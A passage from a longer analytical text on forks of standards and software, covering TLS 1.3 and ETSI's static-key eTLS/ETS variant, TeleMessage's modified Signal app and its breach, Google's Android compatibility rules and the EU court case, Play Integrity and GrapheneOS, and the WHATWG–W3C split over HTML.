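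Forward secrecy means that a stolen long-term key doesn't expose earlier connections. TLS 1.3 provides it through ephemeral Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which both sides choose new secret numbers for every connection. A toy version uses two public numbers, 5 and 23. The server picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power and sends the remainder after division by 23, which is 8. The browser picks 15 and, by the same method, sends 19. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

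19^6 mod 23 = 8^15 mod 23 = 2

Both sides now share the number 2 and derive their encryption keys from it. An eavesdropper has seen only 8 and 19, and with numbers of realistic size, today's computers can't compute the shared secret from them. Afterwards the two sides delete 6 and 15. The server uses its long-term key only to sign the exchange, to prove its identity.

Now suppose the server keeps 6 for a month, so it sends 8 in every connection. Another browser picks 10 and sends 9, and the shared number is 3. Anyone who has the 6 and a recording of the connection can work out the 3, because 9^6 mod 23 = 3, and can do the same for every other recorded connection that month. The browser can't tell from a single connection whether the 8 is new.

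Forward secrecy was optional in TLS 1.2. EFF, a digital-rights group, blames its late arrival on government pressure against strong algorithms, uncertainty about patents and the slow processors of the early 2000s. According to the security company Rapid7 (2016), the IETF's TLS working group removed RSA key exchange, which lacks forward secrecy, from the draft of TLS 1.3 in mid-2014. Under that draft, users would no longer depend on each server's operator to choose forward secrecy.

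### Why financial firms objected

In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy wrote to the working group on behalf of BITS, the technology arm of a trade association that represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. Almost all of these companies used TLS inside their own networks. They copied the encrypted traffic to monitoring devices that held the servers' private keys, and searched the decrypted data for malware, intruders, fraud and leaks. They also needed this data to find faults. *TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center* (Fenter and Witty, 2016), a set of slides for an IETF meeting that November, shows the path through one of 1,500 internet-facing applications, with layers of firewalls, routers and load balancers, any of which could be the source of a failure.

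The law also requires financial firms to store the communications of brokers and some other employees in readable form. Kennedy (2016) pointed out in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* that a firm can fire someone who evades the controls but remains liable for the missing record.

Kennedy considered the alternatives inadequate. Monitoring software on every computer is harder to keep running than a few network devices, and an employee under supervision has physical control of the computer. A proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts traffic adds delay at every layer. A server could export the new key from each session, but nobody knows in advance which session will matter, so a busy firm would have to export and store huge numbers of keys. An intruder who takes over a computer may also stop it from reporting, which could leave network traffic as the only reliable evidence.

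EFF replied that a company that controls its servers can keep logs there and leave out passwords, which decrypted traffic would include. It worried more that public web servers would also adopt the weaker method, deliberately or by accident.

The firms had a real need, and inside a data centre the same company usually owns both ends of the connection. But a server's operator can use a fixed key without asking anyone, and the method also works outside data centres.

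### From the IETF to ETSI

Kenny (2016) refused BITS's late request outright on the working group's mailing list, noting that RSA key exchange had been removed about a dozen drafts earlier. In the same discussion, the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk (2016) suggested that a server could simply keep a fixed Diffie-Hellman key, then wondered whether he should be putting "surveillance-friendly ideas" into people's minds.

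The following July, *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, Droms and colleagues, 2017) formally proposed that idea. IETF groups often judge opinion by asking people to hum. When the chairs did this to decide whether to work on visibility in the data centre, the room was evenly split, according to Russ Housley (2017), one of the proposal's co-authors. In October, *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2017) offered a milder version that required both client and server to agree to the inspection.

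The working group discussed a revised proposal in March 2018. According to the minutes of the IETF (2018), critics complained that nobody had formally analysed the change, that a client couldn't know who would receive its keys, and that governments might force operators to hand them over. One participant added that an intruder could extract everything that crossed the network. Kathleen Moriarty asked whether the design could apply only between servers inside a data centre. Its supporters declined because some clients, such as shop payment terminals, are outside. That weakened their case, since the best argument for inspection was that one company owned both ends of the connection. The chairs asked for another hum and found no consensus to adopt the proposal.

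ETSI had started work on its own variant in 2017, so the two efforts overlapped. ETSI (2018) called the result Enterprise TLS, or eTLS, and presented it in a press release as "created by industry, for industry". The IETF's ban on modified texts didn't stop ETSI, because it didn't need to copy the standard. ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018) refers readers to TLS 1.3 and sets out two differences. The server uses a fixed key pair, which its operator can share with monitoring devices, and the server's certificate carries a notice that identifies the key and describes who may have access to it.

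ETSI acknowledged in the specification that anyone with the fixed key could decrypt every session that used it. Those sessions gain forward secrecy only once every copy of the key is destroyed, so an operator who changes keys daily exposes less than one who changes them yearly. ETSI also argued that without such a variant, companies might block TLS 1.3 and push users back to older, less secure versions.

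Any TLS 1.3 client can connect to an eTLS server, so the operator loses no compatibility by dropping forward secrecy, and c is zero in the earlier rule for when a weaker variant is advantageous. ETSI meant the certificate notice to make the change visible, but it also allowed a version without the notice. In 2018 it described this as a limited exception that it would withdraw once eTLS had enough support. ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (August 2019) instead presents the exception as an ordinary option with no planned end, provided that whoever runs the client learns about the inspection some other way, such as through a workplace policy.

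### A new name and a vulnerability entry

In December 2018 the IETF's two security directors sent ETSI a formal complaint, mainly about the name eTLS. They reminded ETSI that it had written in August 2017 that it didn't plan to use the name TLS except to refer to the IETF's own standards (IETF, 2018). The directors accepted that ordinary TLS 1.3 clients could connect to eTLS servers, but argued that a fixed key broke the assumptions behind TLS 1.3 and made eTLS a different protocol, which needed a different name.

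ETSI gave way and reissued the specification in March 2019 as Enterprise Transport Security, or ETS. EFF had already mocked the abbreviation, proposing that it stand for "Extra Terrible Security."

On 26 February 2019 ETS was also added to the public list of software vulnerabilities, as CVE-2019-9191. The list mostly records mistakes, but this entry describes a deliberate feature. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-9191* (2019) reproduces the entry's one-sentence description, with a medium severity score of 5.9 out of 10. The description says that the protocol lacks per-session forward secrecy, as ETSI itself had written. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-9191* (2019) lists EFF's article among the references. The entry put the objection where security staff look when they assess a product, though it added no technical knowledge.

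### What happened to the idea

ETS is still an active specification, and ETSI's latest version dates from August 2019. Its active status is weak evidence of use, since a standards body can leave an unused document in its catalogue for years. It is unclear how many companies run ETS, partly because much of its traffic would never leave their own networks.

The technique itself has had more success. NIST, the US standards agency, had planned a project on it by the IETF's July 2017 meeting. The project's draft, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2024), demonstrates server keys with a "bounded lifetime", which a company keeps for a set period and shares with its monitoring devices. The approach also covers keys that never change. Two further options are to store each session's keys or to decrypt traffic at a proxy. NIST wanted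 methods that required neither a change to TLS 1.3 nor an alternative standard, so companies can use a fixed key without adopting ETS.

Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) completed the guide that September. Housley and Steven Fenter of US Bank, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal to the IETF, also co-wrote the guide, as did an employee of JPMorgan Chase. The guide covers only traffic inside a company's own environment and describes its methods as "standards-compliant". That description is hard to reconcile with the IETF directors' view that using a fixed key creates a different protocol, although NIST adds rules for deleting keys and assumes that users know about the inspection.

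Two mobile-phone industry bodies, GSMA and 3GPP, took the opposite position. In *NIST*, a message to the TLS mailing list, Preuß Mattsson (2024) reported that both had agreed that new keys for each session were essential and that any inspection should happen at the endpoints. He also criticised NIST for publishing another draft before releasing the comments on the previous one.

The banks did not get the IETF to weaken TLS 1.3 for everyone, though they might have come close, since attendees at a 2017 meeting were evenly split. The option to fork may even have helped the IETF refuse, because the firms could solve their problem without controlling the common text. But web users now rely partly on operators to keep fixed keys inside their own networks.

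### A modified Signal for record-keeping

Signal encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender's and recipients' devices can decrypt them. Government agencies and financial firms often have to keep copies of business messages, and TeleMessage sold them altered versions of Signal, WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat that saved those copies. Its Signal fork, TM SGNL, registered users on Signal's servers and exchanged messages with ordinary Signal users, who had no way to tell that a contact's app was archiving the conversation.

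TeleMessage's customers knew about the archiving because they were paying for it, but the company misled them about how it protected the copies. It claimed in its documentation that messages were end-to-end encrypted from the phone to the customer's archive. Lee (2025), in *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage … can access plaintext chat logs*, examined the Android app's source code and found that the app sent decrypted messages to TeleMessage's own server, which passed them on. TeleMessage could therefore read the messages, as could anyone who broke into the server.

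TeleMessage could still have complied with record-keeping rules if the phone had encrypted each copy so that only the customer could open it, which is roughly what the company claimed to do. The banks at the IETF had a harder problem, because their monitoring devices had to read traffic as it passed.

The app became widely known after a Reuters photographer photographed Mike Waltz, then US national security adviser, using his phone at a cabinet meeting, and the news site 404 Media identified the app on the screen as TM SGNL. Days later, in early May 2025, a hacker broke into TeleMessage's systems. The hacker told Lee and Cox (2025) that it took about 15 to 20 minutes (*The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked*).

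The hacker stole the contents of some private and group messages, the names and contact details of US Customs and Border Protection officials, and data connected with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and other financial firms. One screenshot suggested that there might be 747 of these officials. The hacker did not obtain messages from Waltz or other cabinet members, and Coinbase said it had no evidence that sensitive customer information had been accessed. Lee later listed JP Morgan, the police in Washington and hundreds of others as TeleMessage customers.

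A second hacker then breached TeleMessage, and its parent company, Smarsh, suspended all TeleMessage services. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-47729* (2025), classes the readable copies as "hidden functionality" because they contradicted the documentation. On 12 May the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which gave federal agencies three weeks to deal with it. Customers couldn't fix the flaw themselves because it was on TeleMessage's servers, so SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Flaw in TeleMessage App Used by Ex-National Security Advisor* interpreted CISA's instruction as telling them to stop using the product.

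The severity scores are a poor guide to which weakening did more harm. MITRE's record gives the flaw 1.9 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for ETS. But attackers had already used the flaw to steal private messages, while the ETS entry recorded a trade-off that ETSI had published.

### Names, open review and refusal

The IETF couldn't stop ETSI from publishing its variant of TLS, but by claiming the name TLS it got the variant renamed ETS within about three months. Buyers could then ask whether a product used TLS or ETS, and critics could warn against ETS without seeming to warn against TLS. The renaming didn't stop operators from using a fixed key on their servers and still calling the result TLS 1.3. A conformance test could detect this, but only by connecting to a server repeatedly to see whether the key changed.

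Signal's name offered less protection. A Signal spokesperson told 404 Media that the organisation couldn't guarantee the security of unofficial versions. The White House told NBC News that Signal was approved for government use, but that approval would not by itself cover a modified version. People messaging TM SGNL users never saw the TM SGNL name.

Both variants were open to outside review, but at different times. Critics could criticise eTLS as soon as ETSI published it, and ETSI's own text contained most of what they needed. TM SGNL carried Signal's open-source licence, and TeleMessage had put the Android code on its website. Lee found the code on a Saturday and published his analysis the following Tuesday. By then the first hacker had already broken in. Without the photograph, Lee might never have looked, and other altered apps may well have escaped attention. The published code covered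 only the app, so Lee needed the stolen data to confirm what the server held.

Clients could refuse the fork only in the case of ETS. ETSI itself described an optional kind of client that could reject every server whose certificate carried the notice. In *TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman*, Daniel Kahn Gillmor (2018) wanted to make such rejection compulsory. He warned that a device with the fixed key could alter messages and impersonate users as well as read their traffic. For servers that left out the notice, he suggested that clients remember the keys they had received and end the connection if one reappeared. That would catch some of these servers, but every browser would have to keep extra records. His draft was an individual proposal, due to expire in June 2019, and never had the force of a standard.

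Signal users had nothing comparable to check. TM SGNL connected to Signal in the ordinary way and copied messages on the phone after decrypting them, where neither Signal's servers nor the other person's app could observe the copying. Only TeleMessage's customers could have refused the app, and the description they had of it was false.

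## Android: free code, controlled compatibility

TeleMessage could connect its altered Signal to the real one without anyone's approval. A company that alters Android, the operating system on most of the world's smartphones, can also publish the result freely, but it will have trouble selling phones without Google's cooperation.

Android comes in two layers. Google publishes the code of the lower layer, which covers the basic functions of a phone, under an open-source licence. The upper layer consists of Google's own apps and services, including the Play Store, the main Android app store, which phone makers need a licence from Google to install. The upper layer also contains programming interfaces that other companies' apps use, for example to show a map or deliver a notification. Without these interfaces many apps malfunction, and the EU's General Court found that the gap between them and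 the open code widened throughout the years it examined. Anyone may fork Android, but the fork starts without the Play Store and some of the functions that apps rely on.

### The definition, the test suite and the contract

According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility program overview*, a device maker builds its system from the open code, follows the Compatibility Definition Document, and runs a set of automated checks called the Compatibility Test Suite. It can then ask Google for a licence.

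The definition lists what an app can rely on. Every phone must have a camera, for instance, even though the open code could run on a phone without one. Makers may redesign the home screen and the colours, which rarely affect other companies' apps. Anyone can download the conformance test suite for free. It doesn't cover everything in the definition because, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility Definition Document*, no test suite can be truly comprehensive.

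Phone makers have to meet Android's compatibility definition only if they want to use the Android name or the Play Store, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Compatibility Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Google writes the definition for each version after consulting phone makers. It also controls access to the Play Store. It typically checks a device itself before licensing the store, and passing doesn't guarantee a licence.

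Under these rules alone, a maker could have sold one phone with Google's apps and another running an incompatible fork. Google's anti-fragmentation agreements prohibited this. From at least January 2011, a maker had to sign one before it could license the Play Store and Google Search. The agreement covered every Android-based device the maker sold, including those without Google apps.

Suppose a maker sold 10 million phones a year with Google's apps and hoped to sell 200,000 with a fork. It would have risked fifty existing sales for each new one, so c would be very large in the earlier rule for when a weaker variant is worthwhile. The maker would have risked the same sales if its fork had been safer than Google's version.

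### The European case

FairSearch, an association of technology companies, complained to the European Commission about Google in 2013. In July 2018 the Commission decided that Google had abused its dominant position and fined it €4.34 billion. It objected to four practices, one of which was the anti-fragmentation agreements. Google had also tied its search app to the Play Store, tied its Chrome browser to both, and shared advertising revenue with manufacturers that installed no rival search service across an agreed range of devices. Because the fine covered all four practices, its size is not an estimate of the harm to forks.

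In September 2022 the General Court annulled the finding on revenue sharing, upheld the rest of the decision and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the appeal on 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026).

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026), the General Court concluded from Google's own statements and internal documents that Google had designed the agreements partly to deny unapproved versions of Android a commercial market. When Amazon looked for manufacturers for Fire OS, its own fork of Android, six of the largest phone makers refused, telling Amazon they were worried about a clear breach of their agreements with Google. Batchelor, Terra and Leshev's *Google Android, the Final Chapter* describes the Commission's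 similar theory of harm, that developers of incompatible forks couldn't find the distribution channels they needed to grow quickly.

Google replied that it was the steward of Android and had to protect it from the fragmentation that comes with open-source code. Simcoe and Watson note that Google was itself sued for forking the Java programming platform to create Android.

The General Court's main answer was that Google was defending rules the Commission had not challenged. The Commission accepted that Google could demand compatibility on phones that carried its apps, and objected only to the ban on incompatible devices without those apps. The court saw no reason why keeping those devices off the market was necessary to keep the others compatible. It also doubted that fragmentation threatened Android's survival, given Android's market power.

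Google had also argued that bad forks would damage its reputation. The court suggested reserving the names "Google" and "Android" for compatible devices, and found that Google had offered no detailed evidence that this would fail. The IETF had used a similar remedy when it made ETSI stop using the name TLS. The court also considered that competitors profited from Google's work without paying because Google had chosen to publish the code.

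### What the courts left open

Google's best argument was that even without the agreements, phone makers would have avoided an incompatible fork because it would have lacked the Play Store and Google's programming interfaces. The General Court conceded that Fire OS might have failed partly for other reasons, but said that those reasons weren't independent of Google's commercial policy either. It held that the Commission didn't have to work out what would have happened without the agreements. The Court of Justice agreed, and declined to reassess the facts about Fire OS because it hears appeals only on points of law.

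Google may well have been right about this. If so, the contracts mattered less than the Commission thought, and ending them would do little to help forks, because Google could still make forking commercially costly by withholding its apps.

The General Court thought it unnecessary to decide whether fragmentation is harmless. On appeal, Google complained that the court had looked at how fast Android grew, when it should have asked whether Android would have grown as fast without the agreements. Google suggested a comparison with open-source systems that had done less to prevent fragmentation. That comparison would have been useful, but the Court of Justice ruled the complaint inadmissible.

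The ruling also does little to limit compatibility rules themselves. The courts did not review the contents of Google's compatibility definition, and the Commission did not have to identify which clauses in it restricted competition. Google may still withhold its apps from a device that fails the compatibility test, but it may not use that refusal to control what else the maker sells. The reasoning applies to dominant companies, so a small project that set similar terms would probably face little legal risk.

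Lawyers have read the result differently. After the 2022 judgment, Clifford Chance (2022) pointed out that releasing software as open source can bring antitrust duties, because the law limits how far the owner may restrict forks. Levy, Mostyn and colleagues (2022), in *General Court Partially Annuls European Commission Decision in Google Android*, argue that the judgment raises questions about causation. Their firm represented Google, so they have an interest in saying so. But Van Gerven, Leslie and colleagues, in *Google Android*, raise a related difficulty about the 2026 ruling. The Court of Justice wants every relevant circumstance considered, yet didn't require the Commission to consider Google's free licensing model as a whole.

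### Fire OS and the Chinese versions

Whether Fire OS failed depends on what Amazon wanted from it. Large phone makers never adopted it. But Amazon also sold its own tablets, beginning with the Kindle Fire, and it didn't need a phone maker's consent to use Fire OS on them. It had its own app store and a large business in books and video, so it could do without Google's equivalents. LibreSSL survived in similar conditions at OpenBSD and Apple.

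Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, had less success with Aliyun OS. The General Court discussed the failures of both Aliyun OS and Fire OS, and Google didn't challenge those findings on appeal.

Android without Google is most common in mainland China, where phones generally come without Google's apps and the large makers run their own app stores. The European Commission excluded China from the market in which it found the Play Store dominant. A Chinese maker loses little at home by leaving out the Play Store, because its competitors' phones don't have it either. Many of the large makers license Google's apps for the phones they sell abroad.

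In 2019 US trade restrictions stopped Google from licensing its apps for Huawei's new phones, so Huawei had to try selling them abroad without those apps. Huawei remained a major seller in China, but its sales elsewhere fell steeply. US restrictions also cut its supply of advanced chips, so the missing apps explain only part of the fall. Still, the contrast between China and the rest of the world fits Google's argument that the apps alone could keep makers from using forks.

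### Compatible phones with old security holes

Google's compatibility programme is mainly about whether apps will run, and a phone can run them all while its software contains flaws that Google fixed years ago. Such phones were common for a long time. Google or a chip company sent each fix to the phone maker, which adapted it to each model. Often a mobile operator then tested it again before sending it to customers. Any of these companies could delay or drop the fix.

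*Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (2015), by Thomas, Beresford and Rice at the University of Cambridge, used data from about 20,400 devices and found that on average 87.7% were exposed to at least one of 11 known critical vulnerabilities. Google's own Nexus phones did considerably better than average. These figures describe the phones of 2011 to 2015 and shouldn't be applied to today's, but they bear on Google's defence because its anti-fragmentation agreements were in force throughout those years. The agreements may have kept apps compatible, but they didn't bring users timely patches.

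Google then reduced its dependence on phone makers for updates. With Android 8, in 2017, it separated chip-specific code from the rest of the system, so that a maker could update one without waiting for the other. Since Android 10, in 2019, Google has been able to update some parts of the system directly, through the same channel as its apps, as it already did with Google Play services, the background program that contains many of its proprietary interfaces. Phone makers still have to deliver fixes for the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the chips.

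This helped the owners of neglected phones. It also gave Google more of the work of keeping Android safe, which the developers of a fork without a licence have to do themselves. They can take the open parts of the new code, but they must build, test and distribute the updates.

Phone makers now compete on how long they will provide updates. Motorola promises seven years for its Signature 27, according to *GrapheneOS just confirmed its first supported non-Pixel phone* (Keverenge, 2026). The length of support is a poor guide to how quickly each fix will arrive.

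Google has recently attached a minimum security standard to Play Integrity, a service that makers and users care about because it lets an app check with Google whether it is running on a certified Android phone. Play Integrity replaced SafetyNet, which Google shut down in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). In a post on the Android Developers Blog (2024), Google announced that a phone with Android 13 or later would need a security update from the past year to pass the strongest level of the check. Google had banks and governments in mind. Android Enterprise Community's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes* dates the automatic switch for all apps to May 2025, and Microsoft planned to enforce the new requirement in Intune, its tool for managing employees' phones, by 30 September 2025.

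A phone that falls too far behind on patches now fails the standard and may lose access to an employer's email or a bank's app. The standard is lenient, since a phone can be eleven months behind on patches and still pass.

### Why a bank's app may reject GrapheneOS

GrapheneOS is a fork of Android that adds protections against attack and limits what apps can learn about users. Until now it has supported only Google's Pixel phones. It fails Google's check no matter how recent its patches are.

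Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains why. Even the middle level, device integrity, requires a locked bootloader (the program that decides which operating system can start) and a system image from a certified manufacturer. The strongest level adds the one-year rule for newer versions of Android. These requirements produce some odd results for the phones below, assuming they all have locked bootloaders.

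| Phone | Device integrity | Strong integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, Android 16, patched last month | passes | passes |
| Certified, Android 14, last patched 14 months ago | passes | fails |
| Certified, Android 12, last patched three years ago | passes | can pass |
| GrapheneOS, patched last month | fails | fails |

The third phone can pass because Google doesn't require recent patches on Android 12 or older (Keverenge, 2026, *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*). Google may understandably be reluctant to lock out the owners of old phones that their makers no longer update, but an app that relies on this check to exclude insecure phones will admit some of them and reject a fully patched one.

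The GrapheneOS developers claim that their system is far more secure than anything Google certifies, and that even Google's Pixel software lacks thousands of kernel patches. They are judging their own product and may overstate the difference, but a recently patched system with extra protections is almost certainly safer than one that nobody has patched for three years.

Technically, an app can recognise GrapheneOS without trusting it blindly. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* describes the method, called hardware attestation:

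1. The app asks a protected part of the phone's hardware to create a key and a signed certificate for it.
2. The certificate records which key signed the operating system, how recent its patches are, and which app made the request.
3. The app's server checks the signatures, which an attacker who takes over the operating system can't easily forge.
4. The server compares the operating system's signing key with a list of systems it accepts.

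GrapheneOS publishes its keys for this purpose, one for each of 21 Pixel models, and lists only devices that still receive proper security updates. Google's strongest check uses the same hardware feature. The main difference is that Google decides which operating systems are acceptable under Play Integrity, while the app's developer decides under hardware attestation.

Many developers will prefer to leave the decision to Google. A bank that makes its own list has to judge each fork, add keys for new phones and take the blame for bad choices, all for few customers. Some cheap phones also have faulty hardware attestation, and GrapheneOS itself suggests falling back on Play Integrity for those. Elliott and Lynch (2025), who manage these products at Google, report that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. Apps that chose the service may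 differ from the rest in other ways that explain part of the gap. The figure also covers all kinds of abuse, including altered copies of an app, and doesn't show that excluding GrapheneOS users prevents any of it.

Those users lose some services. Google Wallet doesn't allow contactless payments on unofficial versions of Android. Keverenge lists substitutes, such as Curve Pay in Britain and much of Europe and Mercado Pago in Latin America, but finds North America poorly served, and about 35% of GrapheneOS users live there by the project's count. Some Volkswagen owners with GrapheneOS lost remote access to their cars in 2026, according to *GrapheneOS призывает к бунту* (Antipov, 2026). *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the GrapheneOS developers refuse to imitate a certified phone because they think the imitation would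 keep breaking.

Google doesn't have to forbid anything, because its check identifies phones it has certified and thousands of app developers decide separately to reject the rest. The court case concerned contracts with phone makers, so it largely doesn't affect this arrangement. The GrapheneOS project calls Play Integrity illegal and has suggested legal action against contractors that help banks and governments exclude its operating system, but no court ruling supports its position so far.

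### Fewer releases of the source code

A fork also depends on the original for new code, and Google has made this code harder to track. Google moved all Android development to an internal branch, as Gadget Hacks reports, so outsiders see new work only when Google releases it. Before 2026, Google released the source code of all four quarterly versions each year, but it now releases source code twice a year, in the second and fourth quarters. Google said in a notice quoted in heise's *Android* (2026) that the new schedule suits its way of developing and will "ensure platform stability for the ecosystem".

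A Google spokesperson told Android Authority that the schedule also spares the company from managing several branches of code, and that its commitment to the open-source project hadn't changed. The process for publishing security patches was to stay the same. If Google keeps to that, forks should still get urgent fixes, but they will wait longer for everything else, including new protections that arrive as ordinary features. Unlike the slow GitHub forks that Zhu and colleagues studied, an Android fork can now be late however quickly its developers work, because there may be no new code to pull for several months.

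The GrapheneOS developers say that other phone makers suffer too, because two of the four major Android releases each year now go only to Pixels. This is probably an annoyance for a company like Samsung and a more serious problem for a volunteer project, but both have reason to complain about Google.

In November 2026 GrapheneOS made a more serious accusation, that Google had been asking phone makers whether they worked with the project and threatening them over their licences for Google's apps. TechSpot's *GrapheneOS accuses Google of pressuring phone makers to stay away* (2026) notes that the claims come from one side and that GrapheneOS hasn't named the makers. The GrapheneOS developers also praised Google's engineers, some of whom had added support for the GrapheneOS browser to Google's software. If the accusation is true, Google is again using its apps to influence what makers do with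 other versions of Android, four months after losing its appeal over that practice.

Motorola may provide the first real test. Its Signature 27 is already on sale, and GrapheneOS plans to support it in 2027, once Motorola delivers the necessary firmware and software updates (Sharma, 2026, *GrapheneOS says Motorola jumped the gun with the Signature 27 launch*). Motorola also sells phones with Google's apps, so it has much more to lose than GrapheneOS. The July ruling should protect Motorola in Europe if Google treats GrapheneOS as an incompatible fork, but its customers will still need banks and other app developers to accept the phone.

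## HTML: two standards bodies, one specification again

Google influenced phone makers through contracts and through apps they needed. Browser makers influence HTML, the language of web pages, more directly, because they decide what their browsers do. A rule that W3C publishes has no effect on the web if no browser follows it. Between 2004 and 2019, a few browser companies wrote their own version of HTML and got W3C to adopt it.

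### Why the browser makers left

Around 2000, W3C considered HTML finished at version 4 and began work on XHTML 2, which it intended as a cleaner language. A List Apart explains that XHTML 2 would not have been compatible with existing web pages or even with earlier versions of HTML. Browser makers had little reason to support it, since their users expected old pages to keep working.

At a W3C workshop in San Jose in June 2004, Opera and Mozilla called a vote on whether W3C should extend HTML to support web applications. They lost by 14 votes to eight, according to W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) to do the work themselves.

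Ian Hickson, who edited the new text, recalled that W3C refused when "we" begged to develop HTML there (Hickson, 2011). Dubost (2011) replied that "we" meant a subgroup of browser vendors, and that a majority of W3C's members had said no. Both accounts are probably right. The browser makers lost a fair vote, but the majority couldn't make them implement XHTML 2.

Baron recounts that Hickson had to write the new specification from scratch because W3C's licence didn't let him modify the old one. The ban on forking slowed the WHATWG but didn't stop it. In 2007 W3C changed course and based its own HTML5 on the WHATWG's draft, and two years later it gave up on XHTML 2.

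### One text becomes two

For several years Hickson edited HTML for both W3C and WHATWG. W3C wanted numbered versions that would stop changing, while WHATWG dropped version numbers in 2011 and declared its text a "living standard" that its editors would keep correcting indefinitely. Hickson stopped editing W3C's version in 2012. Creative Bloq's *HTML5 gets the splits* reports that he thought the two texts were unlikely to diverge in a harmful way.

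W3C's new editors copied some of the WHATWG's later changes and added their own. By 2013 W3C was publishing both HTML5 and HTML5.1, and its *Differences from HTML4* (2013) described the WHATWG's text as "a rough superset" of HTML5.1. Anyone who wanted to know what HTML required now had to choose between the W3C and WHATWG texts.

Most of the differences were small, but some affected how programs ran. In a 2014 article for Telerik, the developer Aurelio De Rosa compared the two versions of the rules for notifications, the small messages that a website can display on the user's screen. A chat site might, for example, mark a message as seen when the user closes its notification. Under the W3C's version, the browser sent the site a signal when the notification closed, and the site's code ran. The WHATWG had removed that signal, so the code would never run in a browser that correctly followed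 its version.

De Rosa expected the texts to end up matching whatever browsers did. The WHATWG later restored the signal. It also accepted a version of W3C's rule that a page should have only one "main" element, the part that holds its central content. Hickson had resisted the rule for years. So the texts influenced each other while the organisations were quarrelling.

Accessibility was a more serious matter. *HTML5 Accessibility Chops*, from the accessibility consultancy TPGi, found that most of the differences Hickson had deliberately introduced by then concerned accessibility. For example, his text left out a section of requirements for making canvas content (graphics that a page draws with code) usable by people with disabilities. The WHATWG's version was weaker in this respect. But accessibility requirements help users only if browser developers read them, and Henri Sivonen, a Mozilla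 developer, doubted that W3C had much to boast about if it had made its accessibility improvements in a process that drove those developers away.

### Why implementers read the WHATWG's version

In September 2014, W3C was about to make HTML5 an official Recommendation, the final stage of its standards process. Baron (2014) asked Mozilla's developers for comments in *W3C Proposed Recommendation*, and several answered that the text was already out of date. Anne van Kesteren, who edited specifications for the WHATWG, complained that it was 500 changes behind the WHATWG specification that W3C had copied.

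Boris Zbarsky, a Mozilla engineer, gave the example of WindowProxy. When a page opens a second window, its code receives an object that stands for that window. The object stays the same even if the user goes to another site in that window, so the browser has to redirect every request to the current page. It also has to stop the first page from reading private content in the second. Zbarsky called W3C's definition of this object "bogus". The WHATWG may not have fixed its own definition by then either, since he wrote of the correction as still to come. He worried that W3C would publish the mistake as final and never return to it, while the WHATWG would keep correcting its text.

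W3C would normally have relied on tests to find such mistakes. Its process encouraged working groups to show that two browsers passed each test before a specification could advance. James Graham, who worked on shared browser tests, pointed out that this gave people a reason to write tests that were unlikely to find bugs, because every failure delayed publication. He preferred a test suite that tried hard to break browsers, even if no browser passed all of it. His objection applies to any conformance test written by people who want the product to pass.

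The WHATWG's editors were blunter in *W3C forks HTML yet again*, a statement that van Kesteren (2016) posted on his blog. They called W3C's versions "deficient forks" and cited, as an example, a correction to the settings browsers use to fetch images. They said they had hesitated to post anything because the HTML community had so far ignored the latest fork and they didn't want to draw attention to it.

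### The dispute over the licence

W3C could copy the WHATWG's text because the WHATWG let anyone modify it, but the WHATWG couldn't copy W3C's improvements in return. Van Kesteren refused to join W3C's work as an invited expert because the agreement had a no-forking clause, which he thought would in effect give W3C ownership of his writing.

In 2009 members of W3C's own HTML group asked for a freer licence and listed 11 things they wanted to do with the specification. Most were harmless, such as printing it in a book or copying the description of an algorithm into a program's comments. Two involved forking the specification, either to continue the work elsewhere if W3C stopped or to develop an alternative even if it didn't. W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, wrote that about 80% of the organisations that replied to a 2009 poll of W3C members said they wouldn't support a licence that allowed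 forking. Van Kesteren (2012) posted his letter in *Response from Jeff Jaffe on copyright*.

W3C's Director therefore asked for a licence that would allow everything on the list except forking. This was hard to write because the GPL, a widely used open-source licence, doesn't let anyone add restrictions to a program. If a programmer copied a paragraph of the specification into GPL software, a ban on turning that paragraph into a rival specification would be such a restriction. W3C's *Proposed HTML5 Document License Options* (2011) offered three options. W3C could keep the ban and argue that it was compatible with the GPL, allow people to copy only "reasonable portions", or omit the ban without authorising forks. The HTML group rejected all three.

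Mozilla proposed giving up the copyright. Markham (2011) argued on its behalf that W3C's worry was misplaced, because an altered version would do harm only if browser makers followed it, and a copyright licence was a poor way to stop them. If he published his own version as "GervTML5" and declared himself the new authority on web standards, he said, people would laugh at him. Gregor added that people could already fork HTML5 legally, because the WHATWG offered the full text under a permissive licence.

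W3C's later experience supports Markham. It published altered versions of the WHATWG's HTML, and browser makers still mostly followed the WHATWG, even though W3C had a respected name and hundreds of member organisations. But Markham underestimated the confusion that an official-looking fork can cause. Baron later objected that newcomers were spending their effort improving W3C's copy when the real work was happening elsewhere.

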